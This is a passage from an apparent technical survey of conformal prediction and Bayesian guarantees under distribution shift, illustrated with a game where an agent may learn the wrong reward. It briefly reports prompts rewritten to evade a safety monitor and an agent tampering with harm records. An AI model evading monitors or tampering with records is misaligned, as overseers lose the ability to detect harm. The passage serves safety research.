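Suppose the 99 calibration screens include 79 daylight and 20 night screens, and every night screen scores higher than every daylight one. The ordinary threshold, the 90th smallest score, is then the 11th smallest night score. A new night screen has an 11/21 chance of scoring at or below this threshold, so coverage on the new levels is about 0.5 + 0.5 × 11/21, or 76%. Weighting raises the threshold to the 17th smallest night score, which raises coverage to about 0.5 + 0.5 × 17/21, or 90%.

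The proof changes one step of the rank argument. If we shuffle all 100 screens and forget which one is new, each is equally likely to be the new one under exchangeability. Under covariate shift, that probability is instead proportional to the screen's ratio w, so the ranks have unequal but known probabilities.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, with a 90% target and 5,000 random splits. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of cases without a shift, but only 82.2% after the researchers made some kinds of measurement more common. With the true weights, coverage under the shift was 90.8%.

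A drawback of weighting is that a few heavily weighted cases can determine the threshold. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives about 63 for the 99 screens above. In the airfoil test, coverage varied more between splits with weighting. The weighted intervals were also longer than ordinary intervals based on the same effective sample size, because the researchers had fitted the model to the old distribution.

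Designers rarely know the true ratio, but they can estimate it without new labels by training a classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones. If the classifier gives a case probability c of being new, the case's weight is c/(1−c), up to a constant that cancels. Estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage in the airfoil test. If the designers know that only the share of night levels has changed, the ratio for a screen equals the ratio for its time of day, so they don't need to compare whole screens.

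One of the classifiers that Tibshirani and colleagues used was certain that a case was new about 2% of the time, which made the weight infinite. They avoided this by keeping c between 0.01 and 0.99. If the coin has been moved, a good classifier would be certain every time, because a screen with the coin on a ledge was impossible under the old distribution. The theorem doesn't cover this shift, since it requires every new situation to have been possible under the old distribution.

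With the same limits on c, each of the 99 ordinary calibration screens would have a weight of 1/99, and a ledge screen would have a weight of 99. The ledge screen's share of the total would be 99/(1 + 99), or 99%, all of it at an infinite score, so the method would return {0, 1}, which is correct but uninformative. Even this result depends on the classifier detecting the coin. If its only input is whether the character is at the right end, and the character gets there as often as before, all the weights are equal and the method returns the same wrong sets as ordinary conformal prediction.

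Weighting can help if moved coins are rare in training rather than absent. If their share rises from 2% of screens to 50%, each screen with a moved coin gets a weight of 25, the ratio of the two shares. A new screen with a moved coin then makes up less than a tenth of the total weight once there are about 225 calibration screens, although only four or five of those would show a moved coin.

*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) adapts the method to label shift, where some labels become more or less common (q(y) ≠ p(y)) but cases with a given label look the same as before (q(x | y) = p(x | y)). For example, a pandemic makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms. The weights are now q(y)/p(y), and because the new case's label is unknown, the method computes a separate threshold for each possible label.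 If the weights are known, the guarantee holds for any sample size, but if they are estimated, the paper proves it only in the limit of infinite data.

In the coin game, label shift would mean that successes on the new levels look like successes on the old ones, which is false if the coin is on a ledge. The estimated weights can then be badly wrong. Suppose the character is at the wall in half of the new screens and never gets the coin. A model that equates success with being at the wall made no errors on the old levels, so the designers would estimate from its predictions that half of the new screens are successes, when none are.

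### Subtracting the shift from the guarantee

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, calculate how much coverage an unknown shift can cost. They measure shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let Z be the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with the new case and case i swapped. For any weights wᵢ between 0 and 1 that the designers fix in advance,

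coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two sequences. If the cases are exchangeable, all the distances are zero and the full guarantee holds whatever the weights. With α = 0.1, 99 equally weighted cases and distances of 0.3, the bound is about 60%. With distances of 1 it falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

These distances compare whole sequences and can be larger than the distance between two single cases. If the cases are independent and the new case's distribution is at distance 0.3 from each calibration case's distribution, the swap distance can be as high as 2 × 0.3 − 0.3² = 0.51. That lowers the bound to just under 40%. A simpler bound is better when all the calibration cases come from a single distribution P. Correia and Louizos (2025) note in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal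 Transport* that coverage then changes by at most the distance between P and the new distribution Q.

Suppose R and R′ disagree on 30% of the new screens, and the rest look like ordinary screens. The distance between P and Q is then 0.3, so the simpler bound guarantees 60% coverage. The wall model's actual coverage would be 70%. If R and R′ disagree on every new screen, the distance is 1, and both the bound and the actual coverage are 0.

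Giving recent cases more weight can raise the coverage bound when the distribution drifts. If swapping the new case with the one k steps earlier gives a distance of 0.01k, the bound with 99 equally weighted cases is about 40%. Weighting the case k steps back by 0.95ᵏ instead raises the bound to about 72%. On Australian electricity data, Barber and colleagues found that ordinary conformal prediction's coverage fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while their weighted version stayed close to it.

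Barber and colleagues also prove a stronger bound that uses only the distance between the old and new nonconformity scores. If every coin turns blue, the new screens are at distance 1 from the old ones, but the scores of a model that ignores colour don't change, so the stronger bound shows no loss of coverage. On the ledge screens that the wall model gets wrong, the distance between scores is also 1, so the stronger bound is no better. Computing the stronger bound still requires correct labels for new screens.

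### Choosing which shifts to allow

The designers could instead decide in advance how much shift the sets must withstand. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, guarantee coverage for every distribution within a chosen distance r of the old one. They allow several measures of distance, including the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(q/p) under the new distribution. They prove that the worst case within this distance can be handled by using a higher percentile of the old scores. For KL divergence and a 90% target, the required percentile b, written as a fraction, solves

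0.9 ln(0.9/b) + 0.1 ln(0.1/(1−b)) = r.

The method uses the 93.7th percentile instead of the 90th when r = 0.01, the 98.3rd when r = 0.1, and the 99.97th when r = 0.5. Estimating the 99.97th percentile takes about 3,800 calibration cases. If the actual shift is slightly larger than r, coverage falls only gradually.

Choosing r is harder than computing b. Cauchois and colleagues suggest searching the old data for regions where the sets perform worst, such as all cases where some combination of features is high. Each region must contain a minimum share of the data. They then choose r so that the sets reach their coverage target in those regions too. This is reasonable if future cases will resemble the hardest present ones. The search could find the night levels, but not levels with a moved coin, because the old data contains none.

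No finite r is large enough to include the moved coin either. If even 1% of the new screens were impossible under the old distribution, q/p would be infinite for those screens, which would make the KL divergence infinite too. Cauchois and colleagues require only the distribution of scores to stay within distance r, so blue coins would again be harmless. But the wall model's calibration scores are all 0, so raising the percentile doesn't help, just as lowering α didn't.

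In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) let the designers specify a class of covariate shifts instead of a distance. Each shift multiplies the old density p(x) by some function f(x) and rescales the result. If the class is simple enough, the method achieves its target coverage for every shift in the class at once.

A class can consist of groups that may overlap, such as night levels and levels with moving obstacles. For m groups, coverage within group G lies between 1−α and

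1 − α + m / ((n+1) P(G)),

where P(G) is the group's share of the old distribution. With 999 calibration screens and ten groups, a group that makes up 20% of screens has coverage between 90% and 95%. For a very flexible class, which can approximate any reweighting, the method no longer achieves 1−α exactly, but it can estimate the coverage that it does achieve under each shift.

Multiplying a density of zero by f(x) gives zero, however flexible the class is. No class therefore includes a shift to levels with the coin on a ledge, even a class described as containing all covariate shifts. Adding "coin away from the right end" as a group doesn't help, because P(G) would be zero and the upper limit would disappear.

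### Treating covariate and conditional shift separately

Unlabeled data can reveal a shift in the inputs but not a shift in how labels depend on them. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, argue for handling the two kinds of shift differently. Their method estimates the covariate shift and reweights the calibration scores to correct for it. It then raises the percentile, as Cauchois and colleagues do, but only enough to cover a change of at most r in the distribution of labels for each input.

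In one simulation, the inputs had 50 features, and large prediction errors were somewhat more common in the new distribution. The change in the labels had a KL divergence of 0.01. The distributions are simple enough to work out the ideal intervals for a model that predicts the average outcome exactly:

| Calibration | Interval width | Coverage after the change in labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile of the old errors | 3.29 | 86.4% |
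| 93.7th percentile, for r = 0.01 | 3.72 | 90.0% |

So widening the interval by 13% is enough to restore coverage if the designers know r. Ai and Ren's method also came very close to 90% coverage in the simulation when they set r to its true value, while ordinary and weighted conformal prediction fell short.

Protecting against both kinds of shift with a single distance required much more calibration data. At the strongest covariate shift tested, the inputs alone had a KL divergence of 0.64. A joint distance of 0.65 requires the 99.994th percentile, which needs about 17,000 calibration cases, but the simulation had 1,000. The joint method's intervals were often infinite.

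Ai and Ren found the same pattern on real data. In one test, they used data from New York to predict whether people in South Dakota earned more than $50,000. With an 80% target, ordinary and weighted conformal prediction undercovered, the joint method covered far more than necessary, and their own method was close to the target for a wide range of r. They offer a second version for inputs with many features, where the covariate shift is hard to estimate. Its error depends on the product of the errors in the weights and in the predicted distribution of scores, so it works well if either is accurate.

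The designers still have to choose r. Ai and Ren suggest estimating it from a small labelled sample of the new distribution, or trying several values and comparing the sizes of the resulting sets. The second option shows how the degree of protection affects set size, but not how much protection the designers need.

In the coin game, a learner whose only input is whether the character is at the right end might face no covariate shift. But failure at the right end has probability zero in its old data. Once the character can reach the wall without getting the coin, the KL divergence between the old and new labels is infinite, so again no finite r is large enough. If the input is the whole screen, the labels haven't changed and r can be 0, but the weights are infinite.

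### Bounding the loss with unlabelled cases

Correia and Louizos try to estimate the loss of coverage from unlabelled new cases. They don't know which label is correct, but a classifier gives the scores of all possible labels, so its score must lie between the lowest and the highest. They therefore compare the old scores with two extreme versions of the new ones, one using the lowest score for every case and the other using the highest. The comparison uses optimal transport, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. This gives an upper bound on the total coverage gap, the change in coverage averaged over all values of α from 0 to 1.

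The bound is valid without any assumption about how the labels shift, but it is often loose. For the wall model, one label scores 0 and the other scores 1 on every screen. The calibration scores are all 0, so the bound is 1, the largest possible gap, and it would be 1 even if the new levels were ordinary.

For a tighter estimate, Correia and Louizos replace the lowest scores with those of labels drawn from the model's own predictions, which represents the case where the model is right about the new cases. They replace the highest scores with those of labels chosen at random, which represents the case where the model's predictions carry no information about them. In their experiments, which included corrupted photographs and images from wildlife cameras, the true scores usually lay between the two, but this is not guaranteed.

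On screens where R and R′ disagree, the wall model does worse than random labeling. Random labels would score 0 half the time, while the correct labels always score 1. The tighter estimate puts the coverage gap at ½, but the actual gap is 1.

Correia and Louizos also use their bounds to improve coverage, by weighting the calibration scores to make the bound as small as possible. This can help if some calibration cases are similar in difficulty to the new ones. It can't help the wall model, because all 99 calibration scores are zero and any reweighting of them still gives zero.

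### Shifts that the agent causes

An agent can also change the distribution through its own choices. If it starts jumping onto ledges it used to ignore, it will see different screens even though nobody has changed the game. This kind of shift is easier to correct because the designers can record the probability with which the agent took each action.

Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, develop a method for single decisions. Their data record the outcome of each decision made by an earlier policy, which chose action a in situation x with known probability π(a | x). To predict outcomes under a new policy, they keep the cases in which the earlier action matches the one the new policy would take, and weight each by 1/π(a | x). The weight needs no other factor because the situations are distributed as before and each action has the same effects as before.

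The weights become very large for actions that the earlier policy rarely took. Suppose it jumped onto the ledge with probability π in every situation, and the new policy always jumps. Among n recorded cases, about nπ match, each with a weight of 1/π, so their total weight is about n. The new case adds another 1/π at an infinite score. To keep its share of the total below α, the designers need

n ≥ (1−α) / (απ),

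which is 9/π for α = 0.1. That means 450 recorded cases if the earlier policy jumped 2% of the time, and 9,000 if it jumped 0.1% of the time. Only about nine of them would show the jump in either case. If the earlier policy never jumped, no amount of data is enough.

The weights multiply over a sequence of actions. If the earlier policy took each action in a 20-action plan with probability ½, the plan has a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million. Language models have the same problem, although their probabilities are known exactly. If training makes each word of a 100-word response 1.2 times as likely, the response becomes about 80 million times as likely.

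Even with perfect weights for each action, choosing the action that looks best can make coverage fall far below its nominal level. Suppose a level has ten routes, and the estimated lower bound on each route's reward is valid 90% of the time, independently of the others. Valid bounds equal 0.5 and invalid ones equal 0.8. Because invalid bounds are higher, an agent that picks the route with the highest bound will pick an invalid one whenever there is one. This happens with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so the bound for the chosen route is valid only 35% of the time.

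Zheng and Jin therefore require coverage for the action that the agent actually chooses by worst-case reasoning from its prediction sets. The sets determine the action and the action determines which outcome the sets must cover, so they break the circle by dividing the data into three parts:

1. Fit a model of the outcomes of each action on the first part.
2. Use the second part to settle the policy, which stays fixed from then on.
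3. Calibrate on the third part with weights 1/π(a | x), considering only sets for which worst-case reasoning leads to the same policy.

The agent can't exploit errors in the calibration data because those data aren't used to choose the policy. The chosen action's outcome is in its set with probability at least 1−α, provided the earlier policy's probabilities are known and the distributions of situations and outcomes don't change.

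One test of the method used a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, two thirds of whom, chosen at random, received an email. The agent had to decide whom to email, and the outcome was whether the customer visited a website. The method's coverage stayed close to its target for targets from 80% to 98%. A method that built one set per customer, without accounting for how the email might affect the outcome, had higher coverage than the target required. In a separate simulation, that second method's coverage fell slightly below the target.

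The smaller sets also supported better guarantees. Not emailing a customer was worth 0.40 if the customer did not visit and 0.25 if they did, so a set containing both outcomes could guarantee only 0.25. For strict targets, the method that ignored the email's effect returned such sets more often for customers it did not email. Zheng and Jin's method more often ruled out a visit, which raised the guarantee to 0.40.

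Weights computed from known action probabilities correct only for changes in the agent's behavior. If the recorded data already included levels with coins on ledges, and the earlier policy sometimes jumped for those coins, the weights could restore coverage for an agent that jumps more often. If the designers introduce such levels later, the distribution of situations changes too, and it no longer cancels out of the ratio of new to old probabilities.

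| Repair | What it assumes | Can data check this before anyone labels new cases? | Result when the coin moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for covariate shift | Each situation keeps its label and was possible before | Only whether the situations overlap | Both labels if the weights reflect the coin's position, otherwise wrong sets |
| Weights for label shift | Cases with a given label look the same as before | Unlabelled cases can refute it but not confirm it | The assumption is false and the sets are wrong |
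| Total variation bound | The distance from old to new cases is small | Unlabelled cases can show that the inputs have moved, but not whether the scores have | No guarantee if R and R′ disagree on every new screen, 60% if they disagree on 30% |
| Coverage within a distance r | The new scores stay within r | No | No finite r is large enough |
| Coverage for a class of shifts | The new distribution reweights old situations in a way the class allows | Only the reweighting, not whether labels stay the same | No class includes the new levels |
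| Separate treatment of covariate and conditional shift | Situations overlap and labels change by at most r | Only the overlap | Infinite weights or infinite r, depending on the features |
| Optimal transport with unlabelled cases | Nothing for the loose bound; for the tighter one, that the model does no worse than random labels | Not for the tighter one | The loose bound allows any loss, and the tighter one is wrong |
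| Weights from action probabilities | Only the agent's choices have changed, and the earlier policy sometimes took the new actions | The probabilities are on record, and unlabelled cases can reveal new situations | Works only if the recorded data already include moved coins |

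## Can feedback after deployment restore the guarantee?

The repairs described so far must be made before anyone has labeled a case from the new distribution. Once an agent is running, its designers can review what it did and label those cases. Methods that use this feedback assume much less about the shift, but their guarantee is weaker than coverage for the next case.

### Widening the sets after a miss

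Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, consider cases that arrive one at a time, with each correct label arriving after the method has issued its set. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) replaces the fixed failure rate α in the threshold calculation with a working level αₜ. This level starts at α and changes after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − Zₜ)

Here Zₜ is 1 if the set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers the level, which widens the next set, and a hit raises the level slightly, which narrows the next set. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss. If the level falls to zero or below, the next set contains every possible label.

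Fang gives a one-sided version of the resulting bound. Among the first τ cases, the share of misses is at most

α + (α + γ)/(γτ).

This is 0.1 + 0.15/5, or 13%, for τ = 100 and 10.3% for τ = 1,000. The original bound also limits how far the share can fall below α, but it is looser, allowing a deviation of 19 percentage points at τ = 100.

The proof starts by adding up the updates, which gives a level of α + γ(ατ − S), where S is the number of misses so far. When the level is zero or below, the set contains every label and cannot miss, so the level can fall only from a positive value, and by less than γ. It therefore stays above −γ, so S is less than ατ + (α + γ)/γ. The proof assumes no probability distribution, so the bound holds for any sequence of cases, including one that an adversary picked. But the bound limits only the number of misses and doesn't show which cases the sets will miss.

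Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on daily stock volatility with a 90% target. Intervals with a fixed level failed to cover Fannie Mae's volatility during the 2008 financial crisis, while ACI's coverage stayed close to the target.

ACI helps the wall model much less. Suppose R and R′ disagree on every new screen, and the designers keep using the 99 calibration scores of 0. The first three sets miss, which lowers the level from 0.1 to −0.035. The next nine sets are {0, 1}, which brings the level back up to 0.01, and the method then issues another wrong one-label set. This pattern of nine {0, 1} sets and one miss repeats, giving 12 misses in 100 screens. The bound holds, but every set is either wrong or uninformative. The designers would gain more by retraining the model on the new labels, and Gibbs and Candès recommend refitting regularly to recent data.

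### Controlling the true miss rate

The observed share of misses is partly luck, because a set that had a 50% chance of missing the correct label may still contain it. Fang wants to control the true running average, which is the average, over all cases so far, of each set's probability of missing given what was known when the method issued it.

Fang's method changes ACI in two ways. It adds a margin to the number of observed misses so that, with probability at least 1−δ, the total always stays above the sum of the true miss probabilities. It also keeps a buffer for the misses ACI makes before it adapts. Whenever the total and the buffer leave no room for another miss, the method outputs the all-inclusive set. With probability at least 1−δ, the running average of the true miss probabilities then never exceeds α, whatever shifts occur.

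Any method with Fang's guarantee must, with probability at least 1−δ, issue the all-inclusive set until about time 1/α. An unforeseen shift can make any single informative set almost certain to miss, so the average must always be low enough to stay within α after one such failure. A failure at time t adds 1/t to the average, which is more than α if t is below 1/α. For α = 0.1, the method must therefore issue all-inclusive sets for the first nine cases. Fang's method issues them for longer because of its margin. With δ = 0.05, it does so for the first 41 cases with one choice of margin and for the first 154 with another.

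In a simulation with 10,000 cases, two shifts and a target miss rate of 5%, the true running average miss rate in the median run peaked at 5.9% for ACI and 3.9% for Fang's method. Fang's intervals were at most 7% wider than ACI's. Fang's method gave no information on 16% of the first 4,000 cases and on 3% of later ones.

A running average over a long history barely moves when one set fails, so Fang also considers averages over recent cases. With a fixed window of 500 cases, however, the method met its target only by issuing the all-inclusive set 96% of the time.

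### Labelling a sample of new cases

Instead of waiting for misses, the designers can label a batch of new cases and calibrate on those. Han and colleagues, who proved that unlabelled cases are no substitute, call this a labelled target audit. It gives each of K classes its own threshold:

1. Label a sample of new cases from each class.
2. Compute each case's nonconformity score with its correct label, and sort the scores within each class.
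3. For each class, take the lowest-ranked score that covers at least 1−α of the class with probability at least 1 − δ/(2K).
4. If even the highest score is not safe enough, set the threshold to infinity, so that every set includes the class.

All K thresholds are then simultaneously valid with probability at least 1−δ. The highest of m scores can be too low with probability (1−α)ᵐ. For ten classes, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this probability must be at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which requires m ≥ 57. Each class therefore needs at least 57 labels, or 570 in total, before any finite threshold is possible.

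Accurate thresholds require more labels. Getting every threshold within ε of its ideal value at a fixed confidence takes Θ(Kε⁻² log K) labels, a rate that is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. Halving ε quadruples the number of labels, and the log K factor arises because all the classes must be right at once. Rare classes add further labeling, because the designers must label about 5,700 random cases to find 57 from a class that makes up 1% of new cases.

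In a test with 60 kinds of human action, at least 74 labels per class were needed to get finite thresholds. The sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration on the same labels with 79 labels per class, and 2.25 times as large with 149. Ordinary calibration lacks the high-confidence guarantee.

The coin game has only two classes, success and failure, so 42 labels of each would be enough. But if the coin is never at the right end in the new levels, the wall model gives every real success a score of 1, and "success" goes into every set. If enough failures happen at the wall, "failure" goes into every set too. The audit makes the sets valid, but making them useful requires a better model. The guarantee covers only further cases from the distribution that the designers audited, so they need another audit if they later add fake coins.

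### Detecting a change

To know when an audit is due, designers can test whether new cases are still exchangeable with old ones. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) does this with conformal test martingales. Each new case gets a p-value based on the rank of its score among all the scores so far, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on whether the next p-value will be low or high, at odds that are fair under exchangeability.

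Fair bets don't increase the gambler's expected capital. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches c is therefore at most 1/c. If designers raise an alarm when the capital reaches 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs.

The theorem does not limit how long a real change can go unnoticed. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red ones. With the alarm set to go off when the capital reached 100, the median delay ranged from 29 to 720 red wines, depending on the score. Their bets multiply the capital by at most 1.5 per case, so capital that starts at 1 needs at least 12 cases to trigger the alarm, which in the coin game would mean at least 12 labelled screens.

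The shortest delay came from a score that ignores labels and measures only the distance to the nearest training wine. Such a score detects covariate shift, whether or not the shift is harmful, but it can't detect a change in the labels alone. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that the distribution of any statistic computed from inputs stays the same if the distribution of the inputs does not change.

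Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) use this limitation for diagnosis in *WATCH*. They run one test on inputs alone and another on labelled cases. Their example is a hospital model that predicts sepsis risk from a patient's age. If a new microbe is especially dangerous to children, the mix of patients' ages stays the same but the risks change. An alarm from only the labelled test therefore points to concept shift.

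Some monitors look for signs of harm without labels for the new data. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (*When to Trust a PFN*, 2026) retrain part of a model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on labelled old cases. This is easier when the batch is unlike the old data. They limit false alarms by calibrating on familiar batches. Their proof that the method detects harmful shifts applies only when the shift is severe enough, and the proof's condition held on none of the ten datasets where they checked it.

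### Irreversible misses and misleading averages

When the sets contain reward hypotheses, a single miss can do far more harm than its effect on the average miss rate suggests. ACI widens its sets only after a miss, when the agent may already have acted on the wrong set. That mistake can be undone if a game character runs past the coin, because it can restart the level, but not if a robot drives into lava. Under Fang's guarantee with α = 0.1, up to 1,000 of 10,000 cases can be misses, and a miss that destroys a robot counts the same as one that wastes a minute.

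Feedback can also arrive too late to help. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) points out that a delayed label is useful only if it still carries information about the case being predicted. An agent that carries out a long plan may be in quite a different situation by the time anyone judges the result.

Even when every label arrives immediately, ACI can meet its average error target while missing every screen on which the choice of reward matters. Suppose R and R′ disagree on every tenth screen, and the wall model is right about the other nine. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, nine hits raise ACI's level from 0.1 to 0.145, and the miss returns it to 0.1. The level never falls far enough to widen the sets, so ACI keeps missing every tenth screen and its error rate stays at exactly 10%.

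### Asking before acting

An agent that asks about a case before acting can avoid the first miss. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) study a learner that must either issue a set or ask for the correct label in each round, and never finds out whether the sets it issued were right. It asks at random in a fraction T^(−1/3) of T rounds and uses the answers to choose among a fixed list of thresholds. For M thresholds, its expected coverage is at least

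β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3),

where the designers choose β, and each question counts as a miss. With 32 thresholds and β = 0.95, a million rounds require about 10,000 questions and guarantee 90% coverage. With 8,000 rounds, the learner asks in 5% of them, and the guarantee is only 71%.

Skalse and colleagues tested the method on a monitor that sorts prompts to a language model into safe ones and 13 kinds of risk. Rewriting the prompts to evade safeguards lowered the monitor's accuracy from 79% to 59%. The method queried labels for roughly 5% of prompts and produced sets only somewhat larger than ACI's at similar coverage, although ACI used every label.

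The theorem holds for any sequence of cases fixed in advance, but an agent that learns to jump onto ledges changes which screens it sees next, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Asking at random also offers little protection against a first disaster, since an agent that asks 5% of the time has a 95% chance of not asking about its first ledge screen. Skalse and colleagues prove that choosing more cleverly when to ask cannot improve the guarantee in the worst case, but it may help if the cases have some structure. The cases in the coin game do have structure, so the agent could ask, or decline to act, whenever R and R′ disagree.

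Armstrong argues for asking questions of this kind. One medical classifier appeared to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays but was recognising the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them. He would have the system produce one classifier for collapsed lungs and another for chest drains, then ask its programmers which one they wanted.

### What the person asked may not know

The programmers could answer Armstrong's question at once, because both candidates are easy to describe and X-rays are easy to show. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on Armstrong's proposal, was hopeful about detecting when a concept's possible meanings diverge but much less sure what to do next. In a future advanced AI, the concept might be an extremely complicated abstraction in the system's model of the world, with no pictures to show anyone. Byrnes considered making the AI want to learn what the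 person wants, so that it would use its own intelligence to work out how to ask. But the question would then depend on the AI's motivation to learn what the person wants, so it could not serve as a safeguard for that motivation.

People may also have no answer to give. Armstrong imagines somebody genetically engineering humanoids who strongly want to be slaves but do not enjoy it. People did not form their moral values with such beings in mind, and he thinks they would have to develop those values further to deal with the case. Two thoughtful people might develop them differently, and a label would then record one person's decision rather than what the designers already intended.

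People can give the wrong answer even when a correct one exists, but the theorems about ACI, audits and queries all assume the supplied label is correct. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the 13% bound for ACI after 100 cases rises to 18% for misses of the real answer. Even with a 5% error rate overall, every label on unfamiliar screens could be wrong if the errors are all concentrated there.

Wrong answers do more lasting damage when an agent uses them to eliminate reward functions. If C contains only R and R′, one label for a character touching the coin on the ledge permanently removes R′ if the label is correct and R if it is wrong. If five people each independently make a mistake 10% of the time, their majority answer is wrong only about 0.9% of the time. But if all five see a clip that leaves out the coin, they may all make the same mistake, and showing the same clip to more people won't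 correct it.

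## Is there a guarantee that does not need exchangeability?

Conformal prediction ranks a new case among old ones, so its proof assumes that the new case resembles them. A Bayesian learner instead starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a prior probability, and updates these to posterior probabilities after every observation, based on how well each hypothesis predicted it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the posteriors to build a set that, with high probability, contains the true hypothesis at all times, even if every observation comes from a new kind of situation. This requires only that the true hypothesis is on the list and has a positive prior probability.

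Their candidates are theories that each assign a probability to any sequence of observations. In the coin game, a theory could combine a reward function with a rule for how often people mislabel screens. If the theories differ only in how they predict labels, the source of the screens has no effect on the posteriors. The designers, the agent or an adversary could pick each screen after seeing all the earlier labels.

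### Why the true theory keeps its weight

Let w be the posterior probability of the true theory before the next observation. Write p(z) for the probability that the true theory gives to observation z, and m(z) for the average of all the theories' probabilities for z, weighted by their posteriors. By Bayes' rule, the true theory's new posterior is w × p(z)/m(z), so its inverse is (1/w) × m(z)/p(z). Since z occurs with probability p(z), the average of the new inverse is

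Σ p(z) × (1/w) × m(z)/p(z) = (1/w) × Σ m(z) ≤ 1/w,

where the sums run over the observations that the true theory allows. The inverse posterior therefore never rises on average, whatever has happened before. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale.

Ville's inequality, which limited the false alarms of conformal test martingales, applies to any supermartingale that cannot be negative, so the probability that the inverse posterior ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. If the chance were higher, an investor could buy an asset with this price, sell once it had multiplied by c, and make money on average although the expected price never rises. With c = 1/δ, the inequality gives

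P(the true theory's posterior stays at or above δ times its prior at all times) ≥ 1 − δ.

Bengio and colleagues show that this bound is essentially the best possible. Suppose the true theory assigns the first observation a probability of 5%, a rival theory assigns it 100%, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If that observation occurs, the rival's probability relative to the true theory's rises by a factor of 20 and stays there.

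### Which candidates to keep

Suppose the designers start with 1,000 equally weighted candidates and choose δ = 0.05. The true candidate has a prior probability of 0.001, and with probability at least 95% its posterior never falls below 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. Keeping every candidate whose posterior is at least 0.00005 therefore gives 95% coverage at all times. A candidate drops out only if the data were more than 20 times as probable under the average of the 1,000 candidates as under that candidate.

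Bengio and colleagues use a slightly more inclusive rule. They rank the theories by posterior probability, from highest to lowest, and keep the n-th theory if

posterior of theory n ≥ α × (total posterior of theories 1 to n).

If the posteriors are 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and α = 0.1, the set contains the top two theories, because 0.08 is less than a tenth of 0.98, the sum of the first three posteriors. The total in the rule is never more than 1, so the set includes every theory with a posterior of at least α. For α between 0 and 1, the set is always finite and never empty. By the paper's proposition on "true theory dominance", if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1−δ the set contains the true theory at all times.

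A bound on harm follows directly. With probability at least 1−δ, at every time and for every action under consideration,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the set.

The paper also proves a weaker bound that doesn't require the set. This bound is the highest product of any theory's posterior and its probability of harm, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. If that prior is 0.001 and δ = 0.05, a theory with a posterior of 0.4 and a 1% probability of harm makes the bound at least 80, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

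Suppose that R, the coin reward, and R′, the wall reward, are among the 1,000 candidates, that people mislabel 5% of screens at random, and that ordinary levels have made the other 998 candidates negligible. R and R′ predict the same labels on these levels, so each has a posterior of 0.5, and further ordinary levels would not change this. The set is valid because it contains R, but it gives no answer on the ledge level. Each correct label from that level would multiply the odds in favour of R by 19, so four in a row would push the posterior of R′ below 0.00005. Starting with a million candidates instead of 1,000 would raise the number of correct labels needed to only six.

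If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the posterior probability of the true theory converges to 1, so the designers eventually need only one theory. But this result requires each theory to predict a different distribution, and R and R′ predict the same distribution on ordinary levels.

Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar ambiguity about harm. One theory predicts a 1 in the data when harm has occurred, and another predicts a 1 when somebody has recorded harm. While the recording works, both theories fit the data equally well, and with a small enough α the set probably contains both. If the recording ever fails, the data favour the theory about records, because the learner sees the records. An agent could still avoid the first act of tampering with the records, provided that tampering is harmful according to the theory about actual harm.

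The theorem therefore covers the theory that generates the labels, but that theory may not contain the intended reward. Suppose people label ledge screens according to R′ because they overlook the coin. Four such labels would eliminate R if mistakes were random in every candidate theory. The designers could add a theory that combines R with people who overlook coins on ledges. This theory would survive, but it predicts the same labels as R′ combined with attentive people, so more labels of this kind could not distinguish the two.

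### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their set on a simulated game with ten actions. Each action has ten features that are 0 or 1, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the action's average reward. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all are equally likely at the start. The agent receives noisy rewards, and a reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. Each game lasts at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting. Before every step, a guardrail blocked any action whose estimated probability of causing an explosion was too high.

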